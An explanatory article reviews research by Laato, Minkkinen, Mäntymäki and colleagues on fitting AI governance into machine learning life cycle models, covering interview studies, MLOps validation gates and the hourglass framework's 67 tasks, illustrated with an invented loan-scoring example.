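# Matti Minkkinen and co-authors on AI governance in the machine learning development life cycle

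## AI governance and the development life cycle of machine learning systems

AI governance is the system of rules, practices, processes and tools by which an organization keeps its use of artificial intelligence in line with the law and with its own strategy, values and ethical principles. A system development life cycle (SDLC) is a model of the stages an information system passes through, from first plan to daily operation. In *AI Governance in the System Development Life Cycle*, Laato, Birkstedt and colleagues (2022) tried to connect AI governance with the SDLC for machine learning systems. These are information systems in which at least one component learned its behavior from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote.

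*AI Governance in the System Development Life Cycle* is a paper by Samuli Laato, Teemu Birkstedt, Matti Mäntymäki and Matti Minkkinen, then at the University of Turku in Finland, and Tommi Mikkonen, then at the University of Helsinki. They presented it in May 2022 at CAIN, the first international conference on AI engineering. In the conference program's abstract, they ask how an organization can build governance into the stages of development, and they describe a gap between governance requirements and technical implementation. For example, a company may have a rule that its models must be fair without anyone having worked out what that means for its engineers' daily work. The researchers interviewed AI and software professionals about this and sorted their answers into twenty governance concepts across the design, development and operation stages.

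### What counts as AI governance

The definition of AI governance above condenses one that Mäntymäki, Minkkinen and Birkstedt developed with the legal scholar Mika Viljanen, also in 2022. *Defining organizational AI governance* (Mäntymäki, 2022) defines AI governance as "a system of rules, practices, processes, and technological tools" that an organization employs to ensure that its use of AI fits its strategies, objectives and values, complies with the law, and meets the principles of ethical AI it follows. The organization chooses those principles, so a firm with undemanding ones can easily meet the last requirement.

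Four claims stand behind the definition.

1. AI governance is a system, and its processes have to interlink. A bias test is of little use if nobody has the job of acting on a bad result.
2. It is normative. Its rules, practices, processes and tools are there to steer behavior.
3. It has to cover the whole life cycle of an AI system, from the choice of a use case to the day the organization retires the system.
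4. Several internal and external factors bear on the use of AI at once, and their requirements can conflict. A lender that scores loan applications with a model may find that its most profitable model is one whose decisions it cannot explain to a rejected applicant.

The CAIN paper addresses the third claim. A development team that agrees governance should cover every stage still does not know what to do at each one.

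Organizations often publish ethical principles for AI, which are easily confused with governance. Principles state what an organization wants from its AI, but it still needs people and procedures to achieve it. Keva, which administers the pensions of Finland's public sector workers, distinguishes between the two. The first principle in its *Ethical principles of using AI* (2025) is transparency, and one of the measures listed under it is following Keva's AI Governance Model.

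IT governance determines who may make decisions about information technology and who is accountable for the results, such as which executive approves a new payroll system. Mäntymäki and his co-authors treat AI governance as a part of IT governance that needs special safeguards, because AI systems are IT systems that scale further and act with more autonomy. A payroll system will compute the same deductions next year unless someone changes it, but a loan model that the lender retrains every month may treat the same applicant differently in March and April. Somebody needs the authority to stop that model.

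AI governance also had fewer ready-made models to draw on. According to Birkstedt (2024), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, IT governance has established models such as COBIT, while AI governance has none. This is a slight overstatement, since the US standards agency NIST had published an AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 that covers some of the same ground.

Data governance covers only the data, such as who may read a customer table, where the company stores it, and for how long. It overlaps with AI governance because AI systems take in and produce data. But a lender could handle every record properly and still train a model that underrates applicants from one district, and data governance as companies usually practice it would not reveal the problem.

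Members of the Turku group had already studied how organizations put ethical AI principles into practice. *From Ethical AI Principles to Governed AI* (Seppälä, Birkstedt and Mäntymäki, 2021) used interviews with experts in organizations that deploy AI to identify four sets of practices: governance, AI design and development, competence and knowledge development, and stakeholder communication. Seppälä's master's thesis, *Implementing Ethical AI* (2021), drew on thirteen interviews in twelve organizations and identified much the same four. It also found that regulation, stakeholder pressure, customer trust and risk motivated these organizations more than ethics did.

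Those four sets group practices by kind but do not show when each practice happens in a project. Determining the timing requires a model of the project.

### Waterfall, spiral, scrum and DevOps

A life cycle model gives developers a shared picture of the work. In *Integrating Machine Learning with Software Development Life Cycle Models*, a companion paper to the CAIN study, Laato, Mäntymäki and colleagues (2022) point out that it also lets people who do not write code, such as customers and upper management, follow the developers' work. This second use matters for governance because the people accountable for a system often did not build it.

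Teams seldom follow a development model exactly. In *Machine Learning System Development in Information Systems Development Praxis*, Laato, Minkkinen and colleagues (2024) cite research in which as few as six percent of developers followed a particular method rigorously. Teams may therefore skip a governance step even if their development model includes it. None of the following four models has a specific step for AI governance, but each has points where the lender could add a check on its loan model.

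In the waterfall model, the stages of development follow one another in sequence. Versions differ widely. A common one has six stages: analysis, design, development, testing, implementation and maintenance. Some have thirteen. No stage is meant to repeat, but developers often return to earlier stages in practice, and critics complain that the model represents this poorly.

Checks fit naturally between stages, where someone signs off before work moves on. At the end of analysis, the lender's lawyers could decide which personal data the model may use. At the end of testing, a reviewer could compare error rates across groups of applicants. This makes it clear when each check happens and who is responsible for it. But each check happens only once, so if the lender retrains its model during maintenance, the retrained model does not go through them again.

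Barry Boehm, an engineer at the defense contractor TRW, proposed the **spiral model** in 1988, when software engineers were arguing over the waterfall model. *A Spiral Model of Software Development and Enhancement* opens with several of their slogans, including "The waterfall model is dead", and cites a warning in a 1987 report to the US military that traditional process models discouraged prototyping and software reuse.

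In Boehm's spiral model, a project repeats four phases: the team clarifies its objectives, identifies and resolves risks, develops and tests a solution, and plans the next cycle. The cumulative cost grows with each cycle. The plan starts as a rough concept, becomes a development plan, and later becomes a plan for testing and operation. Georgia Tech's *Spiral Model (Boehm)*, a set of teaching slides, adds that every cycle ends with the question "should we continue?"

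Of the four models, this one has the most obvious place for governance. The lender could list harm to applicants as a risk alongside cost and feasibility, and it would have regular chances to cancel the project. It might not take them, though, because by the third or fourth turn it would have spent a good deal of money.

Scrum also divides the work into cycles, called sprints, which last between a week and a month. By the end of each sprint, the team should have a working version of the system. The team plans the sprint, picks tasks from a list called the backlog, discusses progress and problems as it goes, and ends with a review, where it shows the result and adds new tasks. Testing happens during the sprint rather than in a separate phase.

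A scrum team could add a governance check as a task on the backlog ("compare rejection rates by age group") or as a standing question at the review. Either takes little effort, but somebody has to give it priority over features that the customer can see. Critics also fault agile methods such as scrum for planning in short cycles and losing sight of long-term goals. A two-week sprint is too short to settle, for example, whether the lender should score people with a model at all.

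DevOps merges development with operation, as agile methods had merged design with development. Developers continuously integrate their code into the full system, and an automated pipeline builds it, runs tests and quality checks, and releases the new version. Monitoring tools collect data from the running system, and the team uses these data to plan its next changes. The cycle repeats, sometimes many times a day.

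The lender could add a governance check to its automated tests, so that a version which fails it never reaches customers, and it could add an alarm to the monitoring. DevOps is the only one of the four that treats the running system as a regular source of new work, which makes it easier to continue governance after release. But a committee that meets monthly cannot review daily releases, and Laato and colleagues note in the companion paper that rapid deployment can make DevOps unsuitable where security requirements are high.

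### Why machine learning strains these models

Alenezi (2026), in *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems*, traces the problem to the traditional life cycle's assumption that source code fully determines what a system does. If that assumption holds, engineers can specify correct behavior, implement it and verify it. The assumption fails in several ways for machine learning.

Machine learning systems produce probabilistic outputs. A conventional program in the same state gives the same answer to the same input, so a tester can write down the right answer and compare. The lender's model estimates whether someone will repay, and some estimates will be wrong even when everything works as intended. The requirement therefore has to be a tolerance for how often the model may be wrong, and for whom. Setting that tolerance is at least as much a governance decision as an engineering one.

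A system's behavior also depends on its data. Two teams could run identical training code on different loan records and end up approving different people. Alenezi describes a system's configuration as six parts: the code, a snapshot of the data, the definitions of the features (the transformations that turn raw records into model inputs), the trained model, any prompts, and the computing environment. When a rejected applicant complains a year later, the lender can reconstruct the decision only if it kept every part it used. In supervised learning, a model learns from labeled examples, and Laato and colleagues observe in their 2024 article that the labeling may involve subjective interpretation. A professor of data science told them that a closer understanding of the data can reveal that the data do not meet the original requirements, and the team then has to go backwards.

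Machine learning development is experimental. One of the same interviewees described data science as "still much of experimenting, feature engineering, trying things out". A sprint can end with the team discovering that its approach does not work, which is a useful result though it looks like failure on a schedule. A governance approval given at the start may therefore cover a plan that the team has since dropped.

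Machine learning systems are also hard to inspect. If a programmer writes a rule that rejects applicants by postcode, a colleague who reviews the code can find it. In a deep neural network, the same pattern would be spread over many numerical weights, and people can often study the model only indirectly, through test data or techniques for explaining its outputs. Tests are also inconclusive, because nobody knows the right answer in advance for most possible inputs.

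Finally, a model's performance can change after release even if its files stay the same. The model reflects conditions at the time its training data was collected. If interest rates rise and borrowers behave differently, the lender's model gets worse. Engineers call this drift, and it can be hard to detect. Alenezi cites experiments in which many practical detection methods failed silently. A model can also affect its own future training data. The lender learns about repayment only from the people it approved, so the next model's training data won't show which rejected applicants would have repaid.

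Drift is probably the most serious problem for the stage models. A team can handle probabilistic outputs with better tests and experimental work with looser schedules, but drift means that no approval stays valid indefinitely. It is less clear how much these problems matter in practice. Alenezi concedes that the evidence comes mainly from literature reviews, interviews, surveys and reports from single organizations, and that it establishes the direction of the change much better than its size.

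### MLOps and its gates

MLOps is DevOps adapted to machine learning. Engineers build automated pipelines that extract and curate data, train a model, test it continuously and monitor it in use. MLOps repeats the training as well as the steps in the DevOps loop. In the version Alenezi describes, a drift alarm or a scheduled date starts the pipeline, which fetches fresh data, validates them, trains a candidate model, evaluates it and then registers or releases it. People approve only the consequential cases.

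The evaluation step is the main opening for governance, and Alenezi gives it a precise form. The organization first fixes an acceptance region, the set of configurations it is willing to run:

A(S) = { c : mⱼ(B(c), D) ≤ τⱼ for every j }

S is the specification, c is a configuration, B(c) is its behavior and D is a set of evaluation data. Each mⱼ is a measure of quality and each τⱼ is the limit for that measure (the inequality is reversed for measures where higher is better). The lender might limit the error rate, the difference in error rates between men and women, and the response time. A candidate that meets two of these limits but misses the third is outside the region.

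A validation gate accepts or rejects a candidate on the basis of a finite sample, so it can make mistakes. Alenezi calls a gate statistically sound at level δ if the probability of accepting a configuration outside the acceptable region is at most δ. If δ is 5 percent, an unacceptable model has at most a one in twenty chance of passing.

The risk of accepting an unacceptable model accumulates because the pipeline keeps producing candidates. If fourteen unacceptable candidates come up in a row, each tested on fresh data and each with the full 5 percent chance of acceptance, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51 percent. The lender therefore has to account for its retraining schedule when choosing δ, and it needs a way to withdraw a model that should not have passed.

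MLOps allows further checks around the gate. In a shadow deployment, the candidate model runs on live applications, and the lender logs its outputs without acting on them. In a canary release, the candidate handles a small share of the traffic first. After full release, monitoring can trigger retraining, a return to the earlier version, or an alert to a human. Alenezi synthesized his framework from other people's research and acknowledges that it has not yet been evaluated in real organizations, but practitioners already use the individual techniques.

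A gate can test only a measure that someone has defined and given a limit. The lender's engineers can automate the comparison of error rates between men and women, but not the decision to make that comparison, or to accept a gap of two percentage points and reject one of three. Someone has to make those decisions before the pipeline runs and revisit them when the law or the customers change.

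## The interview study and its twenty governance concepts

For the CAIN paper, Laato and colleagues coded their interviews by attaching short labels to relevant passages, then grouped similar labels into governance concepts. For example, if one person worried about who approves retraining and another about who may switch a model off, a researcher might put both under decision rights. Some of the resulting twenty concepts belong to more than one of the three stages. The full paper is not open access, so this account of its findings is based on its two published abstracts, which do not list the concepts.

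The exact number of concepts probably doesn't matter much. Clustering requires judging how similar two labels must be before they merge, and another team could have drawn twelve concepts or thirty from the same transcripts. Placing the concepts in stages is more useful because it addresses when an organization should do what.

In the conference program's abstract, Laato and colleagues write that their findings contribute to the literature by "bridging the gap" between governance requirements and technical implementation. The abstract published with the paper omits this and keeps a more modest claim, that the study is a step towards understanding how governance connects to the management of machine learning systems. The modest claim seems right, since assigning a concept to a life cycle stage does not implement it.

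### Concepts that span stages

A concept that belongs to several stages can't be completed with a single sign-off. Sanderson, Lu and colleagues illustrate this in another 2022 interview study, *Towards Implementing Responsible AI*. They interviewed 21 scientists and engineers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and also arranged their findings by development stage.

Reliability came up at every stage. When setting requirements, one interviewee wanted systems to fail safely but warned that "there's only so much you can think ahead" about how they might fail. During design, others found that too little training data gave strange results, and that aggregating data to protect privacy could make it less useful. After deployment, a model built on ten-year-old data might not reflect the current risks of a disease, so someone would have to recalibrate it.

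The lender would have the same problem with its loan model. It has to set a tolerable error rate before development starts, check that the training data cover the people who will apply, and watch the errors after interest rates change. The people doing this work may well be in different departments. If the operations team sees the error rate rise but doesn't know what limit the design team set, the monitoring achieves little.

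The CSIRO interviews suggest that practice lagged behind this. People typically considered ethical risks in isolation, and the risk assessments they used were not specific to AI. One interviewee described a lengthy privacy assessment that led the team to build in privacy controls. Sanderson and colleagues call the general approach "do-once-and-forget" and object that it ignores systems that keep learning. Their interviewees considered continuous monitoring after deployment necessary, so they seem to have understood the problem but lacked a risk assessment that addressed it.

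One interviewee regarded explainability as temporary. Once a system worked most of the time, this person no longer needed to know how it worked. This is reasonable if neither the system nor the world around it changes, but a loan model can drift after its users have come to trust it.

Laato and colleagues draw two broader conclusions in the CAIN paper. The first is that AI governance is a complex process with many activities and stakeholders. In the Australian interviews, the people who took part in governing AI systems included some who did not have to write code. One project team suspected that a client was unaware of privacy requirements, so it consulted a privacy officer and then raised the issue with the client. In a medical project, clinicians could send a patient on to the next review even if the system had not flagged that patient as high-risk.

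The second conclusion is that governance requirements and processes vary because development projects are unique. Two projects could share the principle of human oversight and have almost no engineering work in common. Oversight of a medical risk score can mean letting a doctor overrule it, while oversight of a drone can mean giving a remote pilot a switch to disable the system. An interviewee at CSIRO pointed out that the drone may not react if the communications link has failed.

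This second conclusion is plausible, but interviews also tend to produce it, since people talk about the particulars of their own projects. The method shaped the Australian findings too, because interviewees received a summary of the Australian government's eight ethics principles beforehand and discussed the three or four most relevant to their work. Reliability was one of the eight, which partly explains why it came up often. All 21 interviewees also worked for one organization. The Australian study therefore supports the idea that concerns recur across stages, but it can't confirm the particular twenty concepts in the CAIN paper.

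### Nineteen interviews about life cycle models

The companion paper is about why machine learning is difficult to fit into existing life cycle models. Samuli Laato conducted 19 interviews over Zoom or Teams, each lasting 45 to 115 minutes. Every participant had worked closely with machine learning engineering or life cycle management in industry for at least five years. Six were academics, and the others included an actuary, a chief technology officer, software developers and directors of AI startups.

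Laato and colleagues asked three academics with industry ties to suggest interviewees, then asked the people they interviewed for more names. They stopped when three interviews in a row had produced nothing significantly new.

Laato showed each participant the waterfall, spiral, scrum and DevOps models one at a time. For each model, he asked about the participant's experience with it, its strengths and weaknesses, and how well it described machine learning work. Participants then compared all four. Laato coded the transcripts, and the whole team grouped the codes into three themes: changing roles, a shared picture of the work, and tailoring methods to projects.

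The 2024 journal article appears to use the same interviews. The participants' years of experience match person by person, nearly all the job titles match, and many quotations recur. Some details differ. In the article, Laato and colleagues say the interviews lasted 41 to 74 minutes, although their table includes one of 32 minutes. They also say that the last five interviews, rather than the last three, added nothing significant. These differences matter little to the findings, but the two papers are best counted as one set of nineteen people.

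The CAIN study's relation to these interviews is less clear. The 2024 article cites it without saying that the studies share participants. They might, since the research teams overlap and worked around the same time. Until someone establishes whether they do, agreement between the CAIN paper and the other two is weak evidence that either is right.

In the 2024 article, the researchers write that sampling by referral let them reach "respected, knowledgeable, and well-spoken individuals". Such people can explain why a method fails and describe problems that a questionnaire would miss, but nineteen of them cannot show how common a problem is. People also tend to recommend colleagues they respect, who may think as they do, in which case the interviews would stop producing new information too soon. The researchers also acknowledge that nobody in the sample worked on large global IT products.

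### Changing roles and shared pictures

The first theme is who does what. Data scientists generally followed the same process as the rest of their development team, even when their tasks were quite different. They were adopting software engineers' tools, such as version control and automated pipelines, while software engineers felt pressure to learn the basics of machine learning. One AI consultant expected the roles to merge until there were only "developers". Laato and colleagues also thought new roles might appear, such as an ombudsman responsible for AI governance.

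These changes complicate governance because a rule has to apply to somebody. Suppose the lender's policy requires the data scientist to test each new model for bias. If a software engineer later retrains the model through a cloud service, the policy may not assign the test to anyone.

The second theme is that developers, managers and customers need a shared picture of the work. Several developers argued that managers who did not understand the basics of the technology were not qualified to lead a project. The interviewees disagreed about which of the four models was best, but they did not consider any of them obsolete.

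A couple of participants preferred the waterfall model, which surprised the researchers. A data science research fellow called it "the most readable" of the models, but reported having no experience with very big software projects. Others thought waterfall suited projects where the team knew exactly what it was going to build. A professor of data science agreed in principle but had never felt that sure about a project unless the problem was really simple.

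Waterfall also appeals to customers. In the 2024 article, Laato and colleagues quote a consultant who said that customers with bigger projects often want to see a waterfall model because it is "rigid, simple, predictable", though the team may still follow scrum internally. This could be a serious problem for governance. If the lender's board approves the AI model at the end of a testing stage, but the developers test and change it in every sprint, the board's approval doesn't correspond to a fixed point in development.

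One senior data scientist supported the spiral model, comparing machine learning development to growing an onion one layer at a time. Critics disliked the model's four equal quadrants because the phases of a real project need different amounts of work. Some interviewees described scrum as a way of working rather than a life cycle model, and used it with DevOps.

Most participants, particularly those in industry, said that almost all their work already followed DevOps. They valued its focus on the running system and considered this focus essential for machine learning. The actuary said that monitoring a system in production could provide a "trigger" to react when the world changed. The researchers concluded from the interviews that MLOps was the most promising frame for both developers and managers.

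The preference for DevOps may partly reflect habit. DevOps had become popular independently of machine learning, and people who use a method every day are likely to see its advantages. MLOps was not one of the four models that Laato showed, and participants sometimes used "DevOps" and "MLOps" interchangeably. The experienced practitioners interviewed found this way of working suitable, but only a comparison of projects could show whether it produces fairer or more reliable systems than the alternatives.

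A data project lead proposed building governance and automated tests into MLOps pipelines. Laato and colleagues add that this would partly automate the roles of external auditors and managers. The proposal has a clear advantage over the one-time assessments at CSIRO, because a check in the pipeline runs every time the lender retrains its model.

But only one of the nineteen interviewees is on record as making this proposal, and automating an external auditor is questionable. An auditor is valuable partly because they are independent of the team under review. If the lender's developers write the tests for their own model, they may overlook the same problem in both. An auditor could use the pipeline's results as evidence, but would still have to check whether the developers chose the right tests.

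### Tailored methods

The third theme is that teams adapt whatever model they use. A senior developer at a large consulting firm always worked iteratively, preferably with scrum, but some clients were unable or unwilling to take part in the process. A chief technology officer thought daily scrum meetings would waste time on small projects. A professor of software engineering was tired of people cheering for each new model when every organization would have to adapt it anyway.

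Laato and colleagues conclude that contemporary life cycle models seem to accommodate machine learning well, with some adjustments such as the move from DevOps to MLOps. This is more optimistic than Alenezi's argument that learned behavior undermines a basic assumption of the traditional life cycle. Both could be right, because a textbook model may fit machine learning badly even if an experienced team's adapted version works well enough.

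Tailoring makes it harder to standardize governance across an organization, though. If one team at the lender has a formal testing stage and another tests continuously, a rule tied to "the testing stage" will work for only the first team. Tying the rule to something both teams do, such as releasing a newly trained model, would be safer.

The 2024 article keeps the same three themes but adds a theory of how they relate. It draws on practice theory, which treats people's recurring, shared activities as the basic units of social life. On this view, scrum or MLOps is a pattern that a team adapts to its situation, and the team's experience can change the pattern. Laato and colleagues suggest that machine learning first changed people's roles and only later the models, as new habits settled. They present this as an initial insight, and interviews from a single period are weak evidence of which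 change came first.

According to the article, consultants found machine learning projects hard to price because the cost depended on data quality, legal compliance, long-term maintenance and demands for explainability, among other things. A firm that has bid too low for a project has an incentive to spend less on governance work, particularly if the customer did not ask for it.

Two years after the CAIN paper, the researchers still described the literature on AI governance as mainly conceptual. They called for studies of how development teams deal with regulatory and ethical requirements in practice.

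### How developers treat the requirements

Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026) report on such a study in *Engaged AI Governance*. Simon Jarvers was both a researcher and the AI governance officer at a startup that makes training and support software for industrial settings. The company was certified under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Its products were not in the high-risk categories of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, but its leaders decided to prepare for possible future requirements.

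Jarvers extracted fourteen requirements from the Act. In November 2025, eight of his colleagues, seven of them engineers or developers, spent 90 minutes discussing how to meet the requirements. They then placed each one on a chart according to its likely impact and the effort it would take.

Some of the Act's requirements matched what the team already wanted to do. The Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and the developers wanted better records for finding errors, so they installed one tool for both purposes. An engineer said customers' descriptions of errors had often been incomplete, but "now we can trace exactly what happened".

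The company already met other requirements. The Act requires that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious. An audit found that the product's feature names, icons and introductory messages made this clear, so the team only had to document them.

Three requirements fell in the low-impact, high-effort corner of the chart, labelled "Money Pit": technical documentation, formal risk management and data governance. Developers judged the benefits of the documentation beyond compliance to be "negligible". They already looked for risks when they tested and reviewed code, and found the formal process rigid by comparison. Data governance confused them because they built on models that other companies had trained and could not tell what the law required of them.

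Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos explain the pattern by who benefits from each requirement. Participants took requirements seriously if they helped users or developers, and tended to see those that served auditors and regulators as box-ticking. The unpopular requirements are still necessary because, as the researchers point out, outsiders need evidence to oversee an organization that acts in its own interest.

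This complicates the proposal to build governance into pipelines. Logging and performance tests are easy to automate, and developers already like them. A program can check that a risk assessment exists, but it can't easily make anyone think hard about the risks. Automation might therefore make the popular parts of governance easier but do little for the neglected parts.

It also shows a limit of mapping governance onto stages. The lender could assign both logging and documentation to the development stage, and its developers might do the logging carefully but rush the documentation. They can see from the map when to do the work, but they may also need to know why it matters.

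The workshop changed some attitudes. One participant came to see governance "less like a necessary evil". But seven of the eight agreed afterwards that governance requirements compete with product improvements for time and resources. The study covers one small company with supportive leaders and followed the work for only eight weeks. Participants may also have been polite to a colleague whose job was governance.

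Less willing developers can be much harder to reach. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) describes a governance team that offered templates, training and active coaching in responsible AI (RAI). It reports that practitioners outside the team largely ignored the templates, and that data scientists did only the minimum to "check-the-box" when their managers asked. Referral would probably not lead an interviewer to many of these people, and the experts it does lead to can describe in good faith a sensible governance process that their colleagues ignore.

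Research on other companies gives some support to the CAIN paper's basic idea. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of empirical studies, recommends that regulators tie requirements to specific life cycle stages, decision points and workflows so that practitioners are more likely to act on them. It also warns of "symbolic compliance", where an organization adopts the required documents and reviews but changes little else. For example, the lender could complete a fairness form at every stage but never delay a release because of the answers.

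## The hourglass model and its governance tasks at each stage

Three of the CAIN paper's five authors also co-wrote *Putting AI Ethics into Practice* (Mäntymäki, Minkkinen and colleagues, 2022), which describes 67 governance tasks and assigns each to a life cycle stage. The tasks belong to the hourglass model, a framework the team developed with companies in a Finnish research project, Artificial Intelligence Governance and Auditing (AIGA), and updated in February 2023.

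### Three layers

The top of the hourglass is the environmental layer, which contains the outside demands on an organization. These are, roughly from most to least binding, laws, ethical principles and guidelines, and pressure from stakeholders such as customers and investors.

In the organizational layer, managers decide what these demands mean for their organization. They need an AI strategy that fits the wider business strategy, and enough trained staff to carry it out. They also have to state which ethical principles they follow and how much legal and reputational risk they will tolerate. The lender's managers, for example, might have to decide whether more accurate loan decisions justify collecting more personal data.

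The bottom is the AI system layer, where designers and developers put the decisions into practice for each system.

The organization translates demands as they move down through the hourglass. For example, the lender's lawyers and managers have to turn a law against age discrimination into a test that its engineers can run. Some demands skip the middle layer, such as a legal duty to document an AI system, which applies to the system directly.

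Unlike sand in an hourglass, information also moves up. Developers and operators report on their systems so that managers know what AI the organization has. Without these reports, the lender's board could keep adopting stricter principles without learning that its loan model fails to meet them. The organization can in turn try to influence regulators and other stakeholders.

### Eight components and 67 tasks

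The AI system layer has eight components. The table counts their tasks by the stage headings in the framework's appendix.

| Component | What it covers | Before verification | Verification and validation | Operation and monitoring | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI system | Purpose, users, metrics, approval and monitoring of the whole system | 11 | 2 | 3 | 16 |
| Algorithms | Much the same matters for each algorithm in the system | 9 | 2 | 3 | 14 |
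| Data operations | Sources, preparation and quality of the data | 4 | 3 | 2 | 9 |
| Risk and impacts | Possible harm to people, society and the environment | 5 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| Transparency, explainability and contestability | What people can learn about the system and how they can challenge its decisions | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Accountability and ownership | Who is responsible | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Development and operations | Workflows, sign-offs and links to other governance | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
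| Compliance | The laws that apply to the system | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| All components | | 40 | 13 | 14 | 67 |

The stages come from a life cycle that an expert group at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published in 2019. Its four stages are design, data and models; verification and validation; deployment; and operation and monitoring. The first is very broad, and the appendix splits it into planning and design (23 tasks), data collection and preprocessing (2), and building and interpretation (15).

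No task is listed under "deployment", although Mäntymäki and colleagues map the framework onto all four stages. The decision to release a system falls under verification and validation. In task T13, the person responsible for the system reviews its documentation and checks that its impacts are acceptable and that it meets its performance targets. It makes sense to do this before release, but the list has no separate task for the release itself, such as planning a canary release.

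Six of the components run through the whole life cycle because what they cover can change after release. Data can deteriorate, legislators can pass new laws, and a system can gain new users. The tasks in these components therefore tend to come in pairs, one for planning and one for execution. In T10, the organization designs its performance monitoring, with alarm thresholds and named people to respond, and in T15 it carries it out. It also plans and performs "health checks", which are regular, broader reviews of whether the system still suits its purpose and surroundings.

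Accountability and development tasks come mostly at the start because they set up roles and workflows. The organization appoints a head of AI, an owner for each AI system and, where possible, an owner for each algorithm. It also establishes workflows for developing, operating and retiring systems. Mäntymäki and colleagues point out that these areas remain relevant later. The system owner, for example, has duties in most later tasks.

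However, the person appointed to own the loan model may later leave or lose the authority to stop it. T11 lists eight things to review in a health check of the system, including its users, metrics and technical environment, but not ownership, so the lender would do well to add it.

The tasks are numbered by component rather than in the order of the work. T2 gives duties to the head of AI, a role the organization creates in T54. The first survey of relevant laws is T60, though it is meant to prevent investment in a system that the law would not allow. A team that worked down the list from T1 would do both tasks far too late, so it needs the stage headings as well as the numbers.

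The task counts are also a poor measure of effort. Forty of the 67 tasks come before verification, but the lender may do a monitoring task every day for ten years. If a system contains only one algorithm, many of the fourteen algorithm tasks repeat work the organization has already done for the whole system.

### A loan model from first assessment to health check

The following example is invented. It takes the lender's model for predicting loan defaults through six of the nine tasks on risk and impacts.

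**Impact pre-assessment (T40, planning and design).** Before development starts, the system owner makes sure the lender considers potential harm to applicants, other affected people, society and the environment. The team records that the model could deny credit to people who would have repaid, and that this could happen more often to young applicants, who have had less time to build a credit record. Because this is a real risk to individuals, the lender's ethics advisers take part.

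**Non-discrimination assurance (T43, planning and design).** The lawyers and engineers test an early version and find that it relies heavily on the length of an applicant's credit history. Mäntymäki and colleagues give the Finnish Equality Act as an example of a law under which an apparently neutral rule can discriminate, unless the law requires it or it has an acceptable aim and is proportionate. The lawyers accept the aim of avoiding bad loans but consider the effect on younger applicants disproportionate, so the engineers limit the influence of credit history.

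**Impact metrics (T45, verification and validation).** The lender chooses to track the approval gap, which is the approval rate for applicants aged 30 or over minus the rate for younger applicants with similar incomes and debts. In validation the rates are 74 and 71 percent, a gap of three percentage points. The lender can calculate it every month without waiting to see who repays.

**Monitoring design (T46, verification and validation).** The lender sets the alarm at five points. It expects 8,000 older and 2,000 younger applicants a month, so the standard error of the monthly gap is

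√(0.74 × 0.26 / 8,000 + 0.71 × 0.29 / 2,000) ≈ 0.011,

or about 1.1 percentage points. If the true gap stays at three points, chance alone will push the measured gap above five in about 4 percent of months, or roughly once every two years. The lender accepts that many false alarms. It also decides that an alarm goes to the system owner, who has two working days to restore the earlier model or justify keeping the new one.

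**Monitoring (T47, operation and monitoring).** Interest rates rise and the lender retrains the model. The next month it approves 70 percent of older applicants and 62 percent of younger ones. The eight-point gap triggers the alarm, and the owner restores the earlier model. Engineers find that the retrained model relies heavily on how long people have lived at their current address, which also tends to favor older applicants. Staff then reconsider the 760 younger applicants the retrained model rejected.

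**Health check (T48, operation and monitoring).** A year after release, reviewers consider whether the model's impacts still fit the lender's values and risk tolerance. The alarm has not gone off since the incident. But the lender has started to offer loans through a phone app, and many of its new applicants have recently moved to the country. The approval gap by age doesn't measure how the model treats these newcomers, so the reviewers ask for another metric.

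Monitoring can detect that a metric has crossed a threshold, but it takes people doing a health check to notice that the metric is the wrong one to track.

None of the 67 tasks specifies a threshold. Mäntymäki and colleagues call the framework "value-agnostic", and most tasks refer to the organization's values and risk tolerance. A lender with a high tolerance could set its alarm at fifteen points and still complete T46, as long as it stayed within the law. T45 covers only metrics for a system in use, so if the lender wants a large gap to block a model before release, it has to include the gap among the deployment metrics it defines in T7.

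### How the tasks relate to the interview study

Mäntymäki and colleagues cite the CAIN paper once in their argument, to support the claim that organizations need to govern AI systems over their entire life cycles. They cite three other works for the same claim, including the companion paper on life cycle models. They do not say that the 67 tasks are a worked-out version of the twenty governance concepts, although the two papers share three authors and a publication year.

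The hourglass paper bases its tasks on life cycle models that it credits to a different 2022 paper by Laato and others, about trends in the software industry. It also draws on research into IT governance, algorithmic impact assessment, explainable AI and regulation. The interviews may well have influenced authors who worked on both projects, but the hourglass paper does not trace any task to a concept.

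The two papers also divide the life cycle differently. The CAIN paper has design, development and operation stages, while the OECD version combines design and development and treats verification and deployment as separate stages. If verification counts as part of development, 23 of the 67 tasks belong to design, 30 to development and 14 to operation. This mapping is approximate because the CAIN abstracts do not define where each stage ends.

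The three-stage division makes it easy to overlook the lender's decision about whether a finished model is good enough to use. The four-stage division puts the decision to score applicants at all in the same stage as tuning the model, though different people should probably make these decisions. The headings in the hourglass appendix largely solve this problem by separating planning from building.

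The OECD has since changed its own version, and the 2024 revision of its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) has seven phases, ending with retirement. The OECD also notes that the phases are often iterative and not necessarily sequential. The hourglass tasks do cover retirement, since T58 calls for a retirement workflow and T55 makes the system owner responsible for the decision. But these tasks come at the start, so no task at the end of the model's life would remind the lender to carry out the plan.

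### Tests of the framework

Mäntymäki and colleagues developed the tasks over several rounds with AI practitioners, including companies that use AI or advise on it. They also tested the model with a large Finnish financial company. This makes the tasks more likely to be workable, but the researchers do not report how the company used the model or whether any of its systems improved. They describe the paper as an overview and ask for case studies of how organizations govern AI in practice.

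Burns, Edelberg and colleagues at Laurea University of Applied Sciences in Finland later assessed the framework for DYNAMO, an EU-funded project that builds AI tools to help sectors such as healthcare, energy and marine transport withstand cyberattacks. In *AI Governance*, they examined whether the framework could guide the project's compliance with the EU AI Act and concluded that the task list offers "excellent guidance".

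This is weak evidence, because Burns and colleagues reached the conclusion by desk research. They read the AIGA team's publications and official guidance on the Act, but did not carry out the tasks or match individual tasks to individual articles of the law. They also found that the framework could guide DYNAMO only at a general level. Each algorithm would need its own assessment, some of the algorithms did not exist yet, and much of the governance would have to happen "on the fly". They left testing in real conditions for later.

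### The EU AI Act since 2021

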